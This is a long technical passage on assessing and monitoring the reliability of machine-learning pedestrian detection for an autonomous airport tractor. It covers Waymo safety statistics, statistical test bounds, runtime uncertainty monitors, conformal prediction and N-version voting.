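Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars. Waymo's robotaxis now drive more than 4 million miles a week, as Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*. The company's analysis covers 220 million driverless miles through the end of March 2026. If that pace held, the fleet passed 275 million miles during the summer.

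Waymo's after-the-fact analysis counts crashes regardless of fault and compares their rate with that of human drivers in the same areas over the same period, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). The second column below gives Waymo's results, with the crash counts from Alvarez. The other columns are rough calculations from those rounded figures, and the intervals are calculated as if the human benchmark were exact.

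| Crash type | Waymo's result | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Approximate 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 45 fewer (94%) | 48 | 3 | 82% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed | 306 fewer (82%) | 373 | 67 | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 707 fewer (82%) | 862 | 155 | 79% to 85% |

Waymo's most impressive figure, a 94% reduction, is based on about three crashes, or 0.01 per million miles compared with 0.22 for human drivers. The reduction is so large that chance is a very poor explanation for it, even with so few crashes. But small changes in the percentage mean little. The figure was 92% at 170 million miles, and the rise to 94% is well within the uncertainty interval.

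Studies with other comparison groups had similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on automated driving systems (ADS), summarises an earlier study by Kusano and colleagues, who compared 7.1 million Waymo miles with human benchmarks from the literature. They found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among drivers in general. Compared with recent cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the average human-driven car explains little of the gap.

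A 2025 extension to 56.7 million miles split the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that reports to the US regulator, and its results agree with that pattern. However, it lacks mileage data, so it can compare only the mix of crash types, not crash rates.

This is strong evidence about injuries on the roads where Waymo drives, though much of it comes from Waymo. The evidence about deaths is weaker. Even if nobody had died in 220 million miles, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above Kalra and Paddock's 1.09. New cities also start with little evidence of their own. In its *Safety Impact Data Hub Release Notes* (2025), Waymo left Atlanta and Mountain View out of the comparison because it had driven too few miles there.

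The mileage total also combines miles driven by different versions of the software. An August 2025 release led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses, but it caused no known collisions before the recall, so the problem would barely have shown up in a crash rate.

### Starting from what the team already knows

Kalra and Paddock's fleet size is still disputed. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), an exchange on a system-safety mailing list, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly" because 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to allow on the roads in large numbers. Jones's fleet could exist only after someone had approved the car. The same reply applies to using Waymo's mileage to approve a different company's car.

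Strigini criticizes Kalra and Paddock for reasoning as if nobody knew anything about the car except how far it had driven. Any developer would take precautions in building the car, and these justify some confidence in it before the test. Bayesian inference can include that confidence. It starts from a *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. But few engineers could honestly give a probability for every possible failure rate, as a full prior requires.

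*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for much less. The team states only what it can defend, and the method then uses the least favourable prior that fits the statement. Suppose the tractor's team has confidence θ, from design reviews and earlier trials, that the detector misses no more than a fraction ε of people. It wants to show that the fraction is no more than b, which is larger than ε. In the worst case, the good detectors are only just good, with a miss rate of exactly ε. The bad ones have a miss rate just above b, which gives them the best chance of slipping through. After n encounters without a miss, the team's confidence is at least

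θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Suppose ε is 1 in 100,000 and b is 1 in 10,000. A team that starts with 90% confidence reaches 95% after about 8,300 encounters, far fewer than the 30,000 that the 3/n rule requires. Starting from 50%, it needs about 33,000, and from 10% about 57,000. A weak prior can make the test longer than the 3/n rule does because the team is now making a stronger kind of claim, about the probability that this particular detector is good enough.

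The argument then depends on where the 90% came from. One possible source is the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight earlier detectors that all met the 1 in 100,000 limit would therefore justify 90%. But by the 3/n rule, showing that each one met the limit would have taken 300,000 encounters without a miss. Littlewood and Strigini think the formula is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

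For the whole tractor, the gain is modest. With 90% prior confidence that the rate is ten times better than the target, the test shrinks from 30 million hours to about 8.3 million. Prior evidence can make it practical to test a detector, but not to prove the whole vehicle by driving it. As Strigini says of his group's later work, strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

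### Weighting failures by how often conditions occur

A team can also estimate the overall miss rate from small parts. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) does this using an *operational profile*, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use.

They first divide the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer. To choose the size, they measure the shortest distance between two examples with different labels and make the cells narrower than that. In their demonstration, the inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1. The shortest distance is 0.004013, so they use cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

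Next they estimate how often each cell occurs. Most collections of data are too thin to count examples cell by cell, so they spread the weight of each example over its neighbourhood. They then draw random inputs inside each cell and count how often the component gets them wrong. Finally they combine the cells:

λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ

Here λ is the probability that the component misclassifies the next input, wᵢ is the probability that this input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the failure probability within that cell. The method also carries the uncertainty of each estimate through to the total.

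In the demonstration, λ was 0.0049, while an unweighted average over the cells was 0.0030. The weighted figure is higher because the classifier made most of its errors near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were also common.

The classifier's error rate on ordinary test data was 0.018, nearly four times λ. On a second, smaller data set, the test error was 0.080, almost ten times the λ of 0.0083. Dong and colleagues take the low cell-by-cell errors as a sign that the classifier is robust to small changes in its input. But the low errors may instead come from how they treat cells that contain no data, where they take the classifier's own majority answer as the correct one. If a detector missed every crouching mechanic in such a cell, the method would record no errors. A safety assessor should therefore hesitate to replace the test error with λ.

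The published margin of error also needs care. The 97.5% upper limit in the demonstration is 0.004899, barely above the estimate, but applying the paper's formula to the variance listed beside it gives about 0.009.

Camera images raise a further difficulty because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers (eight for a simulated underwater robot) and test only a random sample of cells. They also tried the method on a small ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs. Training the vehicle's detector to resist small disturbances cut average precision on test images from 0.98 to about 0.81, and their reliability estimates suggested that a loss this large could outweigh the gain in robustness.

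Dong and colleagues set out seven assumptions, of which the least likely to hold in practice may be that the data reflect real use. They point out that developers usually balance their training data on purpose, as the UK Ministry of Defence asks them to. The tractor's team therefore needs to work out the weights from a second set of images, taken in service and left in their natural proportions.

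### The same detector in wetter weather

The weights also show what happens to a failure estimate when conditions change. Suppose the tractor's detector misses 1 person in 20,000 when it is dry and 1 in 200 when it rains, and that 1% of encounters happen in rain. Its overall miss rate is

0.99 × 0.00005 + 0.01 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0001,

which is the familiar 1 in 10,000. If 10% of encounters happen in rain, the rate becomes

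0.90 × 0.00005 + 0.10 × 0.005 ≈ 0.00055,

or about 1 in 1,800. The detector is exactly the same, but without other protection the tractor now drives at an undetected person about once in 18,000 hours instead of once in 100,000.

A test result loses value in the same way. If the team tests in natural proportions at 1% rain, only 300 of its 30,000 encounters are in rain. Even if the detector misses nobody, 300 encounters cannot exclude a 1% miss rate in rain. If rain rises to 10% of encounters, that miss rate would by itself cause 1 miss in 1,000 encounters overall. The test therefore supports an overall miss rate of only 1 in 1,000 at 10% rain, compared with 1 in 10,000 at 1% rain.

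The team can protect itself by testing rare conditions more often than they occur. With 15,000 dry encounters and 15,000 wet ones, and no misses, it could claim fewer than 1 miss in 5,000 whatever the share of rain. That claim is half as strong as the original in the usual weather and five times as strong after the change. The team can also record the share of wet encounters in service and recalculate the overall miss rate when that share changes.

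Reweighting works only for conditions that the team has separated, and only while the miss rate within each one stays the same. If the airport issues new dark jackets, the dry-weather miss rate may rise, and reweighting by rain will not reveal the change. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point long before learned detectors were common: nobody could calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment was.

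Strigini agrees that the assumption of unchanged conditions is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful as a check, because a claim that fails even under unchanged conditions is certainly too optimistic.

### What counts as a trial, and who notices a miss

The 3/n rule also requires n to count independent trials. If the tractor's camera takes ten pictures a second and each person stays in view for five seconds, 30,000 pictures contain only 600 encounters. The fifty pictures of one person are nearly alike, so a detector that misses him in the first will probably miss him in the next. A test without a miss therefore supports an upper bound of 1 in 200 on the rate of missed encounters, rather than the 1 in 10,000 obtained by counting every picture as a trial.

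Even separate encounters may not be independent. Suppose the test covers 30,000 encounters with the same 300 airport workers, and whether the detector finds a worker depends entirely on the worker's clothes, which never change. The team then has only 300 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 100. In practice, the number of independent trials lies somewhere between 300 and 30,000, so a team should report how many people, days and places its encounters cover.

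The estimate also depends on reviewers noticing when the detector has missed a person. If they notice only half of all misses, a record with no noticed misses supports an upper bound of 6/n on the miss rate, rather than 3/n. The error is worse if the team uses the detector to pick out the clips that contain people, because anyone it misses is then left out of the test. For a target of 1 in 10,000, labelling errors in 1 clip in 1,000 could outnumber the misses the team is trying to count. Staging some encounters with people at known positions gives an independent check on the reviewers, though staged encounters may not resemble real ones.

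### Whether generalisation bounds can fill the gap

EASA also considers *generalisation bounds*, which come from the mathematics of learning. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse a component can perform on new inputs than on its training data. These bounds are appealing because the developer already has the training data and might not need a separate test.

A simple version shows the price. Suppose the training algorithm chooses from H possible detectors, and the one it picks makes no errors on m independent training examples. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new inputs from the same distribution is then below

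(ln H + 3) / m.

If there is only one possible detector, ln H is zero and the formula reduces to the 3/n rule. The ln H term accounts for using the same examples both to choose the detector and to judge it. With enough candidates, one may fit the examples by luck.

For a neural network, ln H is very large. Even a small network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln H is about 22 million. With a million training images, the bound on the error rate is 22, which is true but useless because no error rate can exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take more than 200 billion images.

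Mathematicians have found much tighter bounds, some of which exploit the fact that a trained network may contain far less information than its size suggests. If a developer could describe the network in only 10,000 bits, using a coding scheme fixed before training, the formula would give a bound of about 0.7% for a million images. That bound is meaningful but still about seventy times too weak for the tractor. An error-free test on 30,000 fresh, independent encounters gives a tighter bound with far less data.

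When a safety assessment needs a number, a separate test is the better source, since bounds of this kind are not yet tight enough to replace it. They may still help a developer compare designs or notice that a network is too large for its data. They also don't account for a wetter season, because they assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

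## Detecting uncertainty during operation and acting on it

A runtime monitor assesses the detector's output for the current image, so unlike the detector's average miss rate, it can indicate when the tractor should slow down for a particular mechanic.

Suppose that at dusk the camera photographs a mechanic crouching beside a cart wheel, and the detector reports the cart but no person. The monitor gives the image a score of 0.83, where a higher score means a less trustworthy output. This is above the team's threshold of 0.60, so the monitor raises an alarm. The planner stops treating the road as empty and slows the tractor to walking pace until the score has stayed below 0.60 for a full second. If the score had been 0.40, the monitor would not have raised an alarm, and the tractor would have driven at the mechanic at its normal speed.

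The team therefore has to decide what to score, where to set the threshold and what the tractor should do after an alarm. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), EASA's guidance lists three things to monitor: the component's input, its output and its internal representation of the scene. The tractor's monitor could check whether the image is too dark, whether a reported person vanishes between two frames, or whether the network's internal activity resembles its activity during correct detections.

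### Confidence and calibration

Most detectors attach a confidence to each object they report. The confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the observed frequency. For example, 90% of the objects reported as people with 90% confidence should be people. A team can check this by grouping outputs with similar confidence and counting the errors in each group.

Good calibration alone does not make a monitor useful. Take the detector that misses 1 person in 10,000 overall but far more in rain than in dry weather. A monitor that gave an error probability of 1 in 10,000 for every encounter would be perfectly calibrated, but it would never give the tractor a reason to slow down. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) measures both qualities with the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the estimated probability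 of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for none). The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

The variance depends only on how often the component errs, so no monitor can change it. Resolution measures how far the estimates for individual cases differ from the overall error rate, and unreliability measures how far they differ from the observed error rates. The monitor that always gives 1 in 10,000 has no unreliability and no resolution. One that gave the separate rates, 1 in 20,000 in the dry and 1 in 200 in rain, would have some resolution and no unreliability. For safety, the worst form of unreliability is overconfidence, where the estimate is lower than the true error rate.

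The detector gives a confidence only for objects it reports, so when it misses a person, such as the crouching mechanic, it gives no confidence to calibrate. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) call such errors silent failures in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. A monitor for missed people therefore has to score the whole image.

### Disagreement between networks

In a *deep ensemble*, developers train several copies of a network from different random starting points and compare their outputs. If the copies disagree, the training data did not settle the answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the usual formula for separating the two kinds of uncertainty:

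H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

Here H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. The average entropy on the right estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two networks assess a dim shape beside a cart. One gives a 90% probability that it is a person and the other gives 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.693. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.325. The difference of 0.368 comes from their disagreement, which more training images might resolve. If both networks had given 50%, the total entropy would be the same but the disagreement would be zero, and a better camera would be more likely to help than more training images.

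An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computing of a single network, and it can still miss dangerous errors. If hardly any training images show a crouching person, all five networks may agree that the road is empty when someone is crouching in front of the tractor.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, developed the *uncertainty wrapper*, which estimates a component's probability of error from outside, without changing the component. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers wrappers preferable to ensembles for safety-related uses because they take into account how confident the user needs to be in the estimate itself.

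*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes how a wrapper uses a decision tree to sort situations into groups. For the tractor, the tree might split first on rain, then on darkness, then on dirt on the lens. The team then counts the component's errors in each group, using data that represent the intended use and were not used to build the tree. The wrapper reports an upper limit on the error probability at a chosen confidence level, rather than the observed error rate.

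Suppose the data contain 3,000 encounters in rain and darkness, and the detector missed nobody in any of them. By the 3/n rule, the wrapper reports an error probability of at most 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. With only 30 such encounters, it would report at most 1 in 10, and the tractor would slow down even though the detector had never failed in those conditions. A second part of the wrapper estimates whether the current input falls within the intended use, and the wrapper combines the two estimates.

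The limit applies to a group of images rather than to each image, so a crouching mechanic in the rain gets the same estimate as a standing one. The tree can hardly split on posture, because that would require detecting the mechanic first. The estimate can also jump when slightly heavier rain moves an image into another group, a problem that the 2022 study tries to reduce.

Wrappers may suit medicine better, where the user often has time to think. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies one to flow cytometry, in which an instrument measures cells as they flow past a laser. The user sees how uncertain each result is and decides whether to use it.

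### Conformal prediction

*Split conformal prediction* offers a way to set a threshold with a guarantee that does not depend on how the network works inside. It has four steps:

1. Set aside n cases with known correct answers that nobody used for training.
2. Score each case by how poorly the correct answer fits the component's output, for example 1 minus the probability that the component gave to that answer.
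3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. Here α is the error rate the team will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For each new case, output every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With n = 999 and α = 0.01, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, say 0.97. Suppose a classifier gives an object on the road a 90% probability of being luggage, 8% of being a person and 2% of being a cart. The scores are 0.10, 0.92 and 0.98, so the output is "luggage or person", and the planner has to allow for a person.

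The guarantee holds if the new case is *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. The score of the new case's correct answer is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th. It ranks in the first 990 places 99% of the time, and whenever it does, the output includes the correct answer.

This 99% is an average over new cases and over the possible sets of held-out cases. With any one set of 999, the long-run error rate will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The guarantee does not cover any single input or particular group. If crouching people make up 1 in 10,000 cases, the method can fail on every one of them and still be right 99% of the time. A stricter α needs more data, and for an α of 1 in 10,000 the team needs at least 9,999 held-out cases.

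The guarantee no longer holds once conditions change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) gives reasons to expect this in real robots: successive measurements resemble one another, operators change their behaviour, hardware wears and sensors drift. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) adds that a robot may meet tasks for which no data was available when the threshold was set.

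Many robot monitors use the same ranking rule on whole runs. The team scores successful runs and sets the alarm threshold near the top of those scores. This limits how often the monitor interrupts a good run, but not how many failures it misses. To limit missed failures, the team has to calibrate on failures. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a monitor that does this and raises an alert whenever the robot comes close enough to a state in which an error occurred. Lowering the permitted miss rate can increase false alarms, and the method needs examples of errors, which are scarce when the detector is good.

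### Inputs unlike the training data

*Out-of-distribution detection* looks for inputs that differ from the training data. Some methods flag any image for which the network has low confidence. Others measure a distance inside the network, such as the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the list of numbers the network uses internally to represent image x, μ_c is the average z for class c, and Σ describes how z varies within the classes. A deviation counts more in directions where the training images vary little.

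Li and colleagues argue that these methods don't measure whether an input is unfamiliar. A network learns only the features that help it distinguish its training classes, and these may not distinguish a new kind of object from a familiar one. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network represented dogs almost exactly as it represented cats, and the Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one, so random guessing would achieve 0.5.

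Confidence-based methods have a different weakness. They measure doubt about which label is right, but a classifier can be confident in a label even when the image is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the confidence-based methods also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Ensembles share this weakness because, as the training data grow, the range of plausible networks narrows and the networks disagree less, even on images unlike anything in the data. Increasing network size helps only slowly.

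One reply to this criticism is that the tests are partly at fault. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a widely used benchmark in which a class from the training data also appeared among the supposedly unfamiliar images. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. However, the paper presents its finding as complementing the criticism, and even supporting it.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safety monitor should discard wrong outputs, and that an unfamiliar input does not always produce one. For example, a detector may easily find a loader in a carnival costume, who looks nothing like the training images, but miss a mechanic crouching in ordinary clothes on a sunny day. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts this standard and defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions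 and accepts correct ones, wherever the input came from.

For the tractor, this is the more useful standard. But a team that trains a monitor to predict errors needs examples of errors, and it has none from conditions it has never met. A check for unfamiliar images is therefore still useful as a partial safeguard. The team also has to retest the check whenever it retrains the detector. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that the pairing of network and detection method accounted for more than 20% of the variation in performance, and that training that made a network more accurate sometimes made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

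### How much monitors catch

A runway-detection experiment shows how much a monitor's false alarms matter. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find the runway in simulated images from a landing aircraft. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images of 79 runways that were not in its training data.

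They then added three monitors. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the ODD. The second checked whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges were in their usual ranges. The third compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections. Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors but also rejected good outputs on 31.1% of all images.

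That result is weaker than it appears, because the monitors rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted. The monitor of internal values caught the most errors relative to the number of images it rejected, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images. The image-property monitor also caught 20% of the errors but rejected 19% of the images, which is hardly better than chance.

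The results changed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of them. The image-property monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. The monitor of internal values caught fewer than 6% of the errors, probably because the noise disturbed it along with the detector. Under moderate frosted blur, the image-property monitor caught only about 16% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good outputs for safety-critical use.

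Valentin and colleagues tried to make the internal check easier to understand. They broke a runway network's internal values into 512 patterns and sorted them into content, such as runway edges, and style, such as haze. A monitor using 34 of the patterns reached an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial dataset, but its usefulness in flight is still unknown.

The monitor built by Zimmermann and colleagues comes closest to what the tractor needs, because it predicts whether a detector has missed a person. It compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model. A trained network turns each into a list of 64 numbers, a and b, and the monitor computes

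s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

the cosine of the angle between them. Training pushes s up for images in which the detector found everyone and down for images in which it missed someone.

They tested it on 2,693 everyday photographs containing 10,777 people. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor's threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. Three methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs reached only about 65%, which supports the objection Guérin and colleagues raised. But the comparison is not quite fair, because those methods learned only from images without missed people.

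Most of the gain disappeared under distribution shift. The share of people detected in rain, snow and fog rose only from 66.1% to 71.4% with the same threshold. The average over six kinds of unusual image, including cartoons and tattoos, rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unusual images as well, but its results contradict this.

Monitoring whole movements may be easier than monitoring single images. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict a surgical robot's next camera image from the preceding images and the robot's commands. The monitor raises an alarm when the actual image is too improbable. They set the alarm threshold by the conformal rule, using only successful runs.

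The test covered four tasks and 320 failures, 90 of which occurred naturally. Huang and colleagues induced the rest, for example by displacing tissue or simulating blood on the lens. With a camera at the robot's wrist, the monitor caught 95.6% of the failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. When they repeated the training from four random starting points, the averages were 93.4% and 4.7%, so the main result was somewhat lucky. When the monitor caught a failure, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. A tractor moving at 5 metres a second would travel almost 5 metres in that time.

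### What an alarm means on the tractor

Suppose the tractor's monitor catches 90% of the people whom the detector misses, early enough for the fallback to work. The tractor then drives at an undetected person

0.00001 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.000001 times an hour.

This is a tenfold improvement but still misses the target by a factor of ten. To meet it, the emergency brake has to stop the tractor in at least nine out of ten of the remaining cases, which may be the hardest ones.

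The same monitor also raises one false alarm every ten hours, or 0.1 an hour. It raises a real alarm 0.9 × 0.00001 = 0.000009 times an hour. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.1) ≈ 1/11,000.

Catching more of the missed people would barely change this, because they are so rare. Even if the monitor caught all of them, only about 1 alarm in 10,000 would be real. For 1 alarm in 10 to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm only about once in 12,000 hours.

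The hypothetical monitor also has a far lower false alarm rate than the published ones. At ten images a second, one false alarm in ten hours means one in 360,000 images. A 5% false alarm rate per image, as in the experiment with photographs, would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce that number but delay the response.

The team also has to show that the monitor catches 90% of the people the detector misses. By the 3/n rule, the monitor would have to catch all 30 in a sample of 30 missed people. If the detector misses 1 person in 10,000, collecting 30 misses takes about 300,000 encounters, or 3 million hours of driving. The team will have to stage difficult encounters instead and argue that the monitor works equally well in unplanned ones.

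### The people who receive the alarms

One supervisor watching 100 tractors would get about 80 false alarms in an eight-hour shift and a real one about once in 140 shifts. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 99.99% of the time, so supervisors are unlikely to keep treating each alarm as an emergency. Zimmermann and colleagues call alarm fatigue a key challenge for monitors of this type.

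A supervisor would usually be too slow to prevent a collision. Rueß and Burton (2022) note in *Safe AI* that emergency braking requires reactions well beyond human ability, so handing control to a person is often not possible. The tractor therefore has to slow down or stop by itself. The supervisor can then decide when it may continue, but after thousands of false alarms, they may wrongly release it. The remote assistant who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals made a similar mistake, even though the car was already stationary. The airport could require the supervisor to check a second camera before releasing a tractor.

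Human judgement is more useful when there is time for it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a system for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the system forecasts how the gas will spread and shows operators how uncertain the forecast is. The operators have minutes to respond before the gas can ignite. A separate shutdown system without AI closes the valves if the hydrogen concentration gets too high. A poor forecast may lead operators to take unnecessary action, but it cannot disable the shutdown system.

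### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more missed people and raises more false alarms. The table shows how this might look for the tractor, with invented figures:

| Setting | Missed people caught | Remaining hazard per hour | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 50% | 0.000005 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 200 |
| Middle threshold | 90% | 0.000001 | 1 in 10 hours | 1 in 11,000 |
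| Low threshold | 99% | 0.0000001 | 10 an hour | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Only the low threshold meets the target without the brake, but it interrupts the tractor every six minutes.

The choice depends on what a false alarm costs. Let H be the harm from driving at an undetected person and c the harm from an unnecessary fallback. If a fraction p of alarms are real, responding to all of them is worthwhile when

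p × H > (1 − p) × c.

At the middle threshold, H has to be more than 11,000 times as large as c. That condition is easy to meet if the fallback causes a delay of a few seconds, but it may fail if the fallback can injure someone.

A team can partly avoid this trade-off with two thresholds. A moderately high score slows the tractor slightly, which loses little time and shortens its stopping distance, and only a very high score stops it. A team can also combine monitors. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a robot monitor that raises an alarm only when the camera images and the robot's planned actions both look abnormal. The monitor detected 91% of failures. A more sensitive variant detected all of them but raised false alarms very often.

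### When stopping is unsafe

Rueß and Burton warn that unnecessary emergency braking can cause severe harm, although engineers often treat stopping as the safe choice. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the tractor's false alarms makes it brake so hard that the tractor behind runs into its carts. That would cause 0.0001 collisions an hour, or about 11 for each time the monitor prevents the tractor from driving at an undetected person (0.000009 times an hour). Most collisions would probably only dent a cart, but some could hurt a loader standing nearby. Slowing down gently would avoid many of these collisions.

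Stopping is not always possible or safe. A landing aircraft has to keep flying, so if a monitor rejects the camera's runway position, the crew needs another source of guidance or enough height to abandon the landing. A drone can hover, but only while its battery lasts. A surgical robot that freezes while gripping tissue may injure a patient who moves.

The right fallback for the tractor depends on where it is. On an empty service road, it can stop. Where aircraft cross the road, a stopped tractor is an obstacle, so the tractor should check the monitor's score before it enters the crossing and wait if the score is high. If an alarm comes when the tractor is halfway across, continuing at walking pace until it is clear may be safer than stopping. A second detector could also take over if it does not share the first one's weaknesses.

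Bad weather can trigger the fallback in every tractor at once. In the runway experiment, the image-property monitor rejected 95% of images in the heaviest fog, although the detector was wrong on only 29%. A hundred tractors with such a monitor might all stop within minutes, some in fire lanes or aircraft crossings, and disrupt the scheduler's travel times. The airport can avoid this by treating dense fog as outside the ODD and sending the tractors to their parking places before the fog is too thick for them to navigate.

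## Backup channels and the problem of shared failures

A fallback helps only if something first detects that the detector's output is unreliable. A backup channel does not depend on that, because it checks for people itself. The tractor's emergency brake is such a channel. It has its own classifier, so it can stop the tractor even when the planner treats the road as empty.

Suppose the brake misses 1 person in 100, and its misses have nothing to do with the detector's. Without the runtime monitor, the tractor then drives at a person whom both have missed

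0.00001 × 1/100 = 0.0000001 times an hour,

which is exactly the target. But suppose that rain at dusk defeats both, so that the brake misses 20% of the people the detector has missed. The result is

0.00001 × 0.2 = 0.000002 times an hour,

which is twenty times worse. The brake's own test results would hardly reveal this. The detector misses only 1 person in 10,000, so the brake can do badly on those few people and still miss just 1 in 100 overall. Both suppliers could meet their specifications while the tractor falls far short of its target.

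### Several models that vote

Another way to add a backup is to run several models on the same task and combine their outputs. Engineers call this N-version machine learning, or N-version programming when the versions are ordinary programs. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compares three rules for combining detectors. The table shows what each rule would achieve with three detectors that each miss 1 person in 10,000, if their misses were independent.

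| Rule | The system reports a person if | Chance of missing a person |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | at least one detector does | 1 in a trillion |
| Consensus | at least two detectors do | about 3 in 100 million |
| Unanimous | all three detectors do | about 3 in 10,000 |

The rules rank in the opposite order for false alarms. Under the affirmative rule, a false report from any one detector stops the tractor, so three detectors cause up to three times as many unnecessary stops as one. The unanimous rule removes most false alarms but misses more people than a single detector would. The consensus rule looks like a good compromise. With one encounter every ten hours, its hazard rate would be 0.000000003 an hour, about a thirtieth of the target.

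Classifiers can also vote with their probabilities. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) distinguishes *hard voting*, in which each model votes for one class, from *soft voting*, in which the system adds up the probabilities for each class. Suppose three classifiers give a dim shape a 45%, 45% and 95% probability of being a person. With hard voting, the system reports no person, by two votes to one, but with soft voting it reports a person because the average probability is 62%. Either method can give more weight to models with a better record. Soft voting relies on calibrated probabilities, since one overconfident network can outweigh two that are right.

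### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

The figures in the table assume that failures are independent, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in 1986. In their experiment, described in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Every version passed 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million random inputs. Versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work by the same team traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

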